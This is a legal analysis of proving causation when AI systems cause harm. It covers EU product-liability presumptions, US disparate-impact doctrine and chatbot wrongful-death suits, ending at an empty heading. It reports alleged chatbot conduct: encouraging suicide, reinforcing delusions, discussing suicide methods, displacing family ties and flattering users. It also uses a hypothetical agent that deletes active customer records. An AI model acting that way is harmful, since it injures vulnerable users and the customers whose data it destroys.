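A court that relaxes the rules on causation may make a company pay for harm it did not cause. The California Supreme Court had shifted the burden of proof in the drowning case, but three decades later it refused to do so in *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (Chin, 2001). Three men attacked Marianne Saelzler while she was delivering a package to a large apartment complex, and the police never caught them. In the previous year, the owners had received 45 reports of broken gates and fences, and police officers had advised hiring daytime guards. The court accepted for the sake of argument that the owners had been careless. It still ended the case before trial, by four votes to three, because Saelzler could not prove that guards or working gates would have stopped these particular men, who might have lived there and had keys.

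An expert had testified that better security would have prevented the attack, but the majority thought the testimony didn't make up for the missing facts. By the same reasoning, a developer could argue that even a thoroughly tested model might have deleted the records. The retailer is in a better position than Saelzler because an expert can run the dropped tests, while she could not rerun the afternoon of the attack with the gates locked.

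Relaxed rules may also deter companies too much. Suppose again that dropping some tests raises the number of mass deletions from 2 to 3 in 100,000 jobs, without preventing any that would have happened anyway, and that each deletion costs $1 million. The carelessness does $1 million of harm for every 100,000 jobs, but if every victim wins under the causal-link rule, the developer pays $3 million.

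Developers could avoid overpaying by taking reasonable care, if they knew what courts would consider reasonable. Few practices for testing AI agents are settled, so a cautious developer might spend $2 million on extra tests to prevent $1 million of harm, or withdraw a useful product. But the ordinary rule makes developers pay too little. Each victim can show only a 33% chance that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, so the developer pays nothing however many jobs it runs, and has no financial reason to restore the tests.

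Proportional damages would make the total correct, since three awards of a third come to $1 million. However, courts would have to reduce awards in strong cases as well as grant them in weak ones. If a claimant with a 60% case still received everything and one with a 33% case received a third, developers would pay for more harm than they caused. Courts would also no longer decide which customer the carelessness harmed. The one customer that lost its records because of the dropped tests would receive a third of what it is owed, while the other two would each receive a third of a loss that the carelessness did not cause.

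## When must the company disprove the link?

Legislatures and courts can also help claimants by changing who has to prove what, usually through a rebuttable presumption. Once the claimant proves one fact, the court treats a second fact as proved unless the other side disproves it. *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek* (2017) distinguishes a *legal* presumption, which a judge must apply, from a *factual* one, which a judge may decline to draw. The malfunction inference in American law is normally factual. The jury may reject it even if the developer offers no evidence, whereas under a legal presumption that developer would lose on the point.

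### A vaccine and a disease of unknown cause

Bobek was advising the Court of Justice of the European Union on a French case about a vaccine. A man known as Mr W received three injections of Sanofi Pasteur's hepatitis B vaccine between December 1998 and July 1999. He fell ill in August 1999, and doctors later diagnosed multiple sclerosis. He and his family sued in 2006, and he died in 2011. No medical research had established a link between the vaccine and the disease. The family relied on the timing, Mr W's excellent health beforehand and the fact that none of his relatives had multiple sclerosis.

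The first French court ruled for the family, but an appeal court in Paris eventually rejected the claim. The EU court's full judgment, *Arrêt de la Cour (deuxième chambre)* (2017), lists the Paris court's reasons. Health authorities had rejected the supposed link, and nobody knew what caused multiple sclerosis. The disease had probably begun months or years before the first symptoms, which made the timing less suspicious. And 92 to 95% of people with multiple sclerosis have no relatives with it.

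That last figure makes the family history almost worthless as evidence. Even if the vaccine harmed only people with no affected relatives, Mr W's having none would be at most 1/0.92, or 1.09, times as likely if the vaccine was to blame as if it was not. By Bayes' rule, this could raise the odds that the vaccine was to blame by at most 9%. Timing is also weak evidence when millions of people receive a vaccine. If a country vaccinated 10 million adults, and 5 in 100,000 adults developed multiple sclerosis each year, about 40 of those vaccinated would by coincidence have their first symptoms within a month of their last injection.

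The EU court had to decide only what kinds of evidence national courts could accept. Its summary, *Judgment in Case C-621/15* (2017), sets out two limits on national law. A country may not insist on proof from medical research, because claims would then be impossible whenever research neither confirmed nor ruled out a link. It also may not treat causation as proven automatically once the claimant establishes a fixed list of facts, because EU law puts the burden of proof on the claimant. Within these limits, a judge may rely on circumstantial evidence that is "serious, specific and consistent". The short time between vaccination and illness, the lack of any personal or family history of the illness, and a significant number of reported cases may together be enough if they make a defect in the vaccine the most plausible explanation.

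Critics can fairly object that a judge could use this ruling to find against a vaccine that scientists have cleared. AP reported at the time that numerous studies had found no relationship between the hepatitis B vaccine and multiple sclerosis. But judges remain free to prefer the studies, and Mr W's family lost. The court's *Follow-up of preliminary rulings* (2017) reports that France's Court of Cassation held in October 2017 that the Paris court had been entitled to find the timing unconvincing.

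The ruling is more useful where no studies exist, as may be true of a new AI model. The retailer could point to the three days between the update and the deletion, the year without a mass deletion, and any similar complaints from other customers. It would still have to show that the update was a more plausible explanation than the employee's rewording.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The 2017 ruling interpreted a directive from 1985. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaced the 1985 directive, covers software and contains several legal presumptions. The court had barred national legislatures from making causation automatic, but EU legislators can change the EU's own rules, and a defendant may rebut every presumption in the new directive.

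The Directive applies to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) It can also cover an older AI system if an update or the system's own continued learning substantially modifies it. The recitals in the Council of the European Union's text, which are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, treat such a product as newly placed on the market.

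Member states have until 9 December to write the Directive into national law. By about August, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve states had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. If a state misses the deadline, claimants there generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

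The retailer can't use these rules, because only natural persons can claim and the Directive excludes data used for professional purposes. But suppose the retailer also sells photo books, and the agent deleted customers' family photographs along with their records. A customer could then sue the developer, as the manufacturer of defective software, for destroying personal data. The customer would have to prove that the software was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the loss, but not that the developer was careless.

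Under Article 9, a customer who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate and can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing. It can also require the developer to present evidence, such as millions of lines of logs, in an understandable form. The recitals extend disclosure to new documents that the developer has to compile from existing material. They don't mention new experiments, so it is unclear whether a court could order the developer to run replays. The developer can ask for the customer's evidence as well.

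Article 10 then sets out when a court must presume a defect or a causal link:

| What has to be shown | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage, in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Defect |
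| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. An agent that deletes 40,000 active customers' records and photographs during a routine clean-up seems comparable, and the logs prove that it issued the commands. The court would therefore presume a defect. Lost data is the typical result of a defect that makes an agent delete too much, so the court could then presume the causal link. But the causation rule applies where a defect "has been established", and Article 10 doesn't make clear whether a presumed defect counts.

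The developer would probably reply that the agent didn't malfunction because it only followed the sentence the employee added. If the court still found a defect, the developer would owe the customer no less because of that sentence. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability, and the retailer is a third party in the customer's claim. The customer's compensation therefore wouldn't depend on dividing blame between two causes that each account for more than 90% of the failures.

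### When proof is excessively difficult

Legislators designed the last presumption in the table for opaque technology. The recitals list machine learning as an example of complexity, along with any causal link that a customer could prove only by explaining how an AI system works internally. The customer has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but does not have to prove the difficulty or explain which features of the system create it. The customer then needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link with the damage, is *likely*.

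The Directive doesn't define "likely" as a percentage, and its effect will vary from country to country. German courts normally require a judge to be convinced to a degree that silences reasonable doubt. A customer there who could show only a 60% chance that a defect caused the loss would ordinarily lose, but might now obtain a presumption that the developer has to rebut. In Ireland, a 60% chance is already enough to win a civil claim, so the presumption would add little unless Irish courts took "likely" to mean something below 50%. Reed Smith notes that proposals in Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". These proposals may conflict with the Directive, which generally doesn't allow countries to be stricter or more lenient than its text.

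A developer can contest the difficulty of proof as well as the defect, for example by letting the customer's experts rerun the job on both versions. This gives developers a reason to keep old versions. But an individual who has lost some photographs may be unable to pay for an expert, and a court would have to decide whether cost counts as difficulty.

Replays could also rebut a presumption, but only if they tested what was presumed. If they showed that the old version deleted records just as often, that would suggest the update was not to blame, but both versions could still be defective. Evidence that someone had tampered with the agent, or that another program had already erased the photographs, would help the developer more.

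The developer also has a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Being unable to explain the model's behaviour is not enough, because tests can reveal that an agent deletes active records even if no one knows why. If a version makes a mass deletion in 42 of 1,000 replays, ordinary testing with similar instructions would have found the defect. The defence is stronger for a failure that occurs once in a million jobs. The Directive lets states exclude this defence, and Finland plans to keep doing so.

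### The directive that would have helped the retailer

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive for claims based on carelessness. Companies as well as individuals could have relied on it, including the retailer. Courts could have ordered providers of high-risk AI to disclose evidence, and could have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did.

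This presumption dealt with the hardest part of the retailer's case. Suppose again that the developer carelessly dropped its deletion tests. The retailer would have had to prove the carelessness, show that it was "reasonably likely" to have influenced the agent's output, and prove that the output caused the loss. The court could then have presumed that the carelessness caused the output. For AI outside the high-risk categories, it would have done so only if it considered this excessively difficult to prove. The 36% chance that the tests would have saved the records falls short of the ordinary standard of proof, but might have counted as reasonably likely.

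The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It formally withdrew the text on 6 October 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). A year later, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for AI liability rules to return. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026). But the AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and supply AI, and doesn't settle how a business proves that a developer's carelessness caused its loss.

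### Presuming that an opaque system malfunctioned

Hiller and Sewell (2025), in *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, propose that American courts create a rebuttable presumption themselves. A court would presume malfunction when three conditions hold:

- the system is an advanced AI system;
- it is opaque; and
- someone used it to make consequential decisions affecting individuals.

Hiller and Sewell defend the presumption on grounds of common sense, probability, fairness and efficiency. Fairness is the strongest argument, since the company usually has the records and the system. The argument from probability is harder to accept, because none of the three conditions concerns a failure. If 95 of every 100 releases are sound, as in the earlier example, most advanced and opaque systems have no serious defect. A court that presumed malfunction from these conditions alone would usually be wrong until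 the company replied. The court could reduce these errors by also requiring some sign of failure, such as a surprising pattern of decisions.

The retailer would struggle to meet the third condition. Closing a customer's account affects an individual, but the proposal seems better suited to decisions such as hiring. Presuming a malfunction would also not prove that it caused the loss.

Hiller and Sewell derive a second presumption from the first for *disparate-impact* discrimination. This is the American rule that an employer can be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group, whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court established it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a power company had required a high-school diploma or test scores for jobs that did not need them. Congress later wrote the procedure for claims about race, sex and some other characteristics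 into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act:

1. The worker proves that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an alternative that would have served its needs with less disparity.

The burden moves to the employer only after the worker has proved causation, and the employer must then prove a justification. The worker can prove causation without knowing the mechanism. If a recruiting program recommends 30% of white applicants and 15% of equally qualified Black applicants, no one has to identify the weights responsible. Title VII also lets a worker challenge a whole decision-making process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis, a provision that fits a neural network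 well.

Opacity is still a problem at the first step. Alcorn (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making in Employment*, argues that it makes causation harder to prove and that the doctrine needs to adapt. An applicant may not know that software rejected them, let alone how it treated everyone else. An expert with access to the program could resubmit the same CVs with one detail changed, just as investigators replay an agent's job, but an applicant without access has only their own rejections. Hiller and Sewell's presumption would help here, before the employer has to justify anything.

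The best-known test of these rules is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for jobs through Workday, which sells recruiting software to employers. *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers* describes his claim that the software relied on biased training data. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he had applied. That timing is good evidence that software made the decision, but not that race, age or disability affected it.

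In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Neither ruling found that the software had discriminated. If the age claim succeeds at the first step, the defence will differ from the one under Title VII, because the federal age-discrimination statute lets a defendant prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

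Private claimants will get less help from the federal government. In April 2025, President Trump announced a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and the Justice Department repealed its regulations on it, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate*. An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so workers can still sue under it.

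### Laws that leave causation alone

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI *autonomously* caused the alleged harm. The statute expressly preserves other defences, so a defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, or show that someone else was at fault.

If the retailer sued in California, AB 316 would bar the developer from pleading that the agent had acted on its own and that no company was therefore responsible. The developer could still argue that the employee's sentence caused the deletion, or that the dropped tests would have found nothing. The retailer's burden of proof would not change. Developers have had little success with the barred defence anyway, though removing it may save claimants the cost of arguing about it.

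The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would go further on fault. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. As with the Rhode Island bill, victims might not have to prove that the developer was careless or what the dropped tests would have found, but they would still have to prove which model harmed them. The retailer might again not count as a third party.

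### Paying without blaming anyone

The United States already pays for some injuries on weaker evidence of causation than an ordinary court would expect. Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, when lawsuits were driving companies out of the vaccine market. A person who believes that a covered vaccine injured them files a claim against the government instead of the manufacturer. Officials called special masters decide the claims, and a tax on each dose pays for the awards. The claimant doesn't have to prove that the vaccine was defective or that anyone was careless.

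One of the programme's two ways to prove causation uses a table of vaccines, injuries and time limits. If an injury on the table begins within its time limit, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it. One example is anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, within four hours of a tetanus vaccination. The government can rebut the presumption by proving another cause. This is close to the automatic rule that the EU court forbade in national product-liability law, but here the legislature chose the list and no company is accused.

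For an injury that isn't on the table, the claimant has to meet the test from *Althen v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2005). Margaret Althen developed inflammation in her nervous system after a tetanus vaccination. The special master rejected her claim partly because she had no medical literature to support it, but a federal appeals court held that the statute did not require any. The court asked instead for a medical theory connecting the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect showing that the vaccine was the reason for the injury, and an appropriate interval between the vaccination and the injury. The claimant must still show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury, but can do so with weaker evidence, relying on a doctor's reasoning without any epidemiological study. Later decisions have insisted that the theory be sound and reliable, not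 merely plausible.

This test would be too easy to pass in a case about an AI agent. The retailer's expert could theorise that the update made the model take loose instructions more literally, use the logs to trace the steps from the instruction to the deletion, and point to the three-day interval. Such a story is too easy to come up with, which is also the problem with Hill's test of plausibility, and nobody has the independent knowledge of the model's weights needed to check it the way immunologists can check a theory about a vaccine.

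A table might work better. Under one, a fund could pay whenever an agent deleted more than 1,000 active records in one job within 30 days of an update, unless the fund's administrators could show another cause. It would pay some customers whose losses had nothing to do with the update, but quickly and without expensive trials. Article 8 of the EU Directive allows national compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people who can't recover from any liable company.

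Congress had a special reason to protect vaccine manufacturers, because vaccination also protects people who aren't vaccinated. The case for giving AI developers the same protection is less clear. The vaccine tax also doesn't vary with the safety of the product. If AI developers paid a flat charge per job into a fund that replaced lawsuits, they would have little financial reason to reduce failures. Charging developers more if their agents fail more often would restore that reason, but someone would have to measure the failure rates.

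### Making it pay to find out

The rules on proof also affect whether a company looks for the cause in the first place. Suppose the retailer's claim is worth $2 million, and an investigation would cost the developer $100,000. There is an even chance that it would show the update was to blame, in which case the retailer would obtain the report and win. Otherwise the developer would be cleared. Without an investigation, the retailer has a 10% chance of winning under the ordinary burden of proof, and is certain to win if the court presumes the link and the developer can't rebut it. The developer's average cost would be:

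| | Developer investigates | Developer does not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer has to prove the link | $1.1 million | $0.2 million |
| Developer has to disprove the link | $1.1 million | $2 million |

Replacing the ordinary burden with the presumption means the developer saves $900,000 by investigating instead of by remaining ignorant. These numbers are invented, and real developers have other reasons to investigate, such as keeping their customers. But the direction of the incentive doesn't depend on the exact figures, as long as a claimant with no report usually loses under the ordinary rule.

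American courts generally exclude evidence of later repairs when a claimant uses it to prove negligence or a defect, so a developer can withdraw an update without giving the retailer an admission to use against it. Many courts, however, protect only the repair itself and let claimants use the investigation that led to it. The EU Directive protects repairs less. Courts assessing a defect must take account of a recall or other safety intervention, though releasing a better version doesn't by itself make the old one defective.

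A presumption can penalise a developer that investigates honestly and finds nothing. When a failure occurs once in 100,000 jobs, even a thorough set of replays may be inconclusive, and a small company may not be able to afford one. The developer would then pay for a failure that its product may not have caused. Judges can limit this risk by accepting a good controlled comparison as a rebuttal, without demanding an explanation of the mechanism that nobody could supply.

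Penalties for failing to disclose evidence discourage a developer from hiding a report, but they can also discourage it from writing one. Under Article 9, a developer has to hand over relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and a court presumes a defect if it refuses. A developer that writes no report or deletes its logs every week has nothing to disclose. It might still face a presumption based on obvious malfunction or excessive difficulty, but not one for failing to disclose.

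The Directive partly closes this gap where another law requires logging. According to the recitals, a product that lacks legally required means of recording its operation breaks a mandatory safety rule, so the court presumes a defect. But the retailer's agent, which tidies a customer database, probably falls outside the high-risk uses for which the AI Act requires logs. Stanciuc also reports that the EU has delayed a core part of that Act. The developer of an ordinary business agent may therefore be able to discard the logs without triggering either presumption, unless a contract or national law requires it to keep them.

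## How have courts treated causation in chatbot injury cases?

When someone dies or falls ill after long conversations with a chatbot, a transcript usually records everything the model wrote, so no one has to infer what it did, as investigators might if an agent's logs were missing. The parties argue about whether the company's carelessness caused the model to write those words, and whether the words caused the injury.

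Replay experiments can help show whether a defect caused a chatbot's reply, but not whether the reply caused the injury. Suppose a chatbot gave a suicidal user a reply that encouraged suicide, and the company had dropped a planned safeguard. An expert could replay the conversation up to that point 1,000 times on the released version and 1,000 times with the safeguard restored. If 600 replies encouraged suicide without the safeguard and 60 did with it, there is at least a 90% chance that the missing safeguard caused the original reply. But the experiment can't show what the user would have done after a better reply. If a better reply had only a 30% chance of saving the user's life, the chance that the missing safeguard caused the death is between 27% and 30%, well short of what a civil court requires.

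Replays also become less useful as conversations get longer. A user's messages respond to the model's earlier replies, so if a reply in the first week had been different, the user would not have sent the same messages afterward.

According to the law journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), negligence and wrongful death claims will probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case. The main rulings so far have only decided whether such claims can go ahead, and none found that a chatbot had caused an injury.

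### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after months of using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out Garcia's allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), a ruling on the defendants' request to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so none of them had been proved.

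Garcia alleged that her son became addicted to the app within a couple of months. He withdrew from his family, left the school basketball team and believed he was in love with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and asked the chatbot what it would say if he could come home right away. It urged him to, and he took his life moments later.

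The timing of that exchange is strong evidence that it was somehow connected to his death, but doesn't show what he would have done without the exchange. The words "come home" don't refer to suicide, so a jury would have had to decide what he took them to mean. The defendants might have pointed to his distress at losing his phone, and Garcia could have replied that he was so distressed because he depended on the app. The therapist's mistake shows a weakness in diagnosing a cause by ruling out the others, since a doctor can't consider a cause that nobody has mentioned.

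In May 2025 Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She had to decide whether the app counted as a product, because Florida's strict liability for defects covers only products. Courts usually don't treat words and ideas as products. She allowed the product claims so far as they arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

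That is a but-for claim about the conversations, and it does not establish whether they caused the death. The claim is also doubtful for some of the defects. The app was rated for ages 12 and over at the time, so an age check alone would have let a 14-year-old in. The check could have made a difference only if the app had also treated him differently from an adult, for example by blocking sexual conversations.

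Conway looked at causation more closely in the claim about deceptive practices. Garcia complained that some characters claimed to be licensed therapists and that many insisted they were real people. She alleged that her son believed the characters were real, but not specifically that he believed the therapists were licensed. Conway found that the son had a valid complaint about the human-like design. This is sensible, because a false claim is unlikely to harm someone through deception if they don't believe it.

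Garcia also said that if the company had warned her of the dangers, she would have kept her son off the app. The defendants objected that she had not described any habit of reading warnings or monitoring his use of technology. Conway knew of no authority requiring a claimant to do so at this stage. At trial, however, Garcia's knowledge of the risks, or a failure to read existing warnings, could have defeated the claim.

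The law professor Eric Goldman criticised the ruling soon afterwards in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He calls the line between defects in the app and ideas expressed within it "illusory", because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He also asks whether Garcia would ever have seen a warning, since her son was the user. If Goldman is right about the line, claimants have a problem with causation too. Their best evidence is about particular words in the chatbot's output, but they have to blame features of the design, and then show that different features would have led to different words and a different outcome.

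No jury considered any of this. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case but gave them 90 days to reopen it or finalise the settlement, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). CNN's Duffy reported that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, but the terms were not immediately available. A settlement is poor evidence of causation, because a company may pay to avoid the expense and publicity of a trial. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

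Families don't always have access to the transcript. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee that her lawyers had reviewed her son's last messages but she had not been allowed to see them because the company claimed they were trade secrets.

### Is suicide an intervening act?

Courts traditionally treated suicide as an *intervening act*, a free choice that breaks the legal chain between a defendant's carelessness and a death. The defendant could then escape liability even if the death would not have happened without its carelessness. Exceptions included cases where a hospital had custody of the patient. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a careless defendant is not liable if the victim understood the act and could have resisted the impulse, but may be liable if its carelessness caused a mental illness that made the impulse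 uncontrollable.

Under that rule, a claimant needs evidence about the victim's state of mind as well as the chatbot's effect on it. A transcript in which the victim calmly weighs up suicide could help the company, even if the chatbot encouraged it.

Conway treated the issue as a question of duty. In Florida, people normally have no duty to prevent another person's suicide unless they have taken custody and control of that person. Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of her son, but argued that their control of the app was enough. Conway noted that Garcia had cited no authority for this. She relied instead on a broader Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others has a duty to reduce it if they can control it. Conway did not rule separately on whether the suicide broke the chain of causation.

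A good argument supports her approach. If releasing an app is careless *because* it might lead vulnerable users to harm themselves, it would be odd to excuse the company because one of them does. But this shows only that the suicide shouldn't automatically excuse the company. Garcia would still have had to prove that her son would have lived without the company's wrongdoing.

Character.AI compared the case to a 1980s lawsuit in which parents blamed Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" for their son's death (ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*). The comparison is weak on foreseeability because a chatbot, unlike a record, generates its reply for one person, who may have just mentioned suicide. But the user's messages also shape the reply, so the company can also argue that the user steered the conversation.

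### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, his parents sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, for wrongful death and for defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT tried to displace his ties to his family and discussed methods of suicide with him. It quotes a message in which ChatGPT told him that his brother knew only the side he let people see, while ChatGPT had "seen it all". His parents also allege that OpenAI's own systems tracked his decline but never stopped it.

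The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether OpenAI had rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market to win the AI race.

In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused a teenager's death by suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company as saying that a full reading of his chat history shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about having recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it. Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that the company also raised misuse and limits on its liability as defences.

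Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have died even without ChatGPT, but they don't prove it. A company that carelessly harms a vulnerable person can't escape liability just because a stronger person would have been unharmed. The history supports both sides, because Adam was already at serious risk but had lived with that risk for several years before he started using the chatbot.

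The figure of 100 referrals means little unless we know how many messages he exchanged and what the other replies were. It does suggest that one more referral would have made little difference, which weakens any claim that ChatGPT should simply have repeated the advice. But according to Fortune, the family alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were and still didn't end them. The fact that he ignored the advice is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if ChatGPT had ended the conversations. The answer to the but-for question therefore depends on which precaution the family says OpenAI should have taken.

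To link the allegedly rushed release to Adam's death, the family would have to show that the tests OpenAI left out would have found the harmful behaviour, as with the retailer's dropped tests. They would also have to show that OpenAI's response to those tests would have saved him. A test made up of single questions could easily miss behaviour that develops over months of conversation. Replaying Adam's transcript on the released version would show how reliably it produced the harmful replies, but not whether the missing tests would have found them.

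The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users came out two weeks after Adam died, so any flattery in his conversations must have come from an earlier version.

The misuse defence looks weaker. In product cases, misuse usually defeats a claim completely only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's later estimate of how often users show signs of suicidal planning makes it hard to call such conversations unforeseeable. A jury could still find that a user who deliberately got around a safeguard was partly responsible.

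In early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated the Raine case with others against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, and National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. As of October, the proceeding was still expected to grow. Coordination lets claimants share evidence on general causation, such as internal research on how often ChatGPT reinforces delusions, but each will still need evidence of specific causation.

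### Delusions, psychosis and medical advice

San Francisco Superior Court's coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also lists cases including *Shamblin*, *Lacey* and *Brooks*. Across the proceeding, the claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves. In a related case over the death of Joshua Enneking, the lawyers allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o without meaningful safety testing (Tech Justice Law).

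Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits on 16 October and expected them to join the others. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. His family's lawyers say that he had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. They allege that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who brought the other two suits, say months of manipulation by ChatGPT gave them psychosis, from which they are now recovering.

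OpenAI could not use Habib's medical history the way it used Adam Raine's. But a lack of known risk factors is only weak evidence for any particular cause, as it was when Mr W's family blamed a vaccine for his multiple sclerosis. Some illnesses begin without warning, and teenagers can hide distress from their families. What ChatGPT wrote, and how Habib's own messages changed over the three months, would be better evidence.

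In another suit, a California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). His illness is an obvious alternative explanation, but if he had earlier manic episodes that didn't involve a chatbot, an expert could compare their length and severity with those of the latest one. The comparison would be rough, because his medication and circumstances may also have changed.

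Transcripts are especially useful in delusion cases because every message is dated, so they can show, as a one-off survey can't, whether a user arrived with a delusion or first mentioned it after the chatbot suggested it. If Hill's and Works's symptoms eased when they stopped using ChatGPT, that would further support their claims, though episodes of psychosis can also end for other reasons, such as treatment.

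In a lawsuit over a murder-suicide, the alleged chain of causation includes another person's choice to kill the victim. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, decided that a similar case in state court was not a reason to halt the federal one. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as doubting that the state case would resolve the federal one. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT had caused either death. OpenAI could argue that Soelberg's deliberate killing of his mother was an intervening act, and the family would have to show that this kind of violence was foreseeable.

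Causation may be easier to prove when a chatbot gives medical advice. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to taper off the drug that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Doctors already know that stopping such drugs can cause seizures, so her parents don't need new research on chatbots to establish general causation. They would have to prove that she followed the schedule, that she wouldn't have stopped the drug without it, and that stopping led to her death. Pharmacy records and medical tests could help prove some of this.

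A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). His claim resembles a late-diagnosis claim. If there was a 70% chance that he would have seen a doctor in time without the advice, and a 60% chance that earlier treatment would then have prevented the embolism, the combined chance is only 42%, so the embolism would probably have happened anyway.

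If these cases go to trial, the claimants' experts will have to satisfy Rule 702 in federal court or similar rules in state court. Population studies of chatbot harm can't yet separate cause from effect, so many claimants will probably rely on psychiatrists who have read the transcripts. A psychiatrist who knows that the user died may see a fatal influence in ordinary replies. One safeguard would be to mix the transcript with those of similar users who came to no harm, cut them all off before the outcome, and ask the psychiatrist to pick out the one from the user who died. A correct choice would show that the conversation was unusual, but not that the chatbot was the reason.

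### The social media cases

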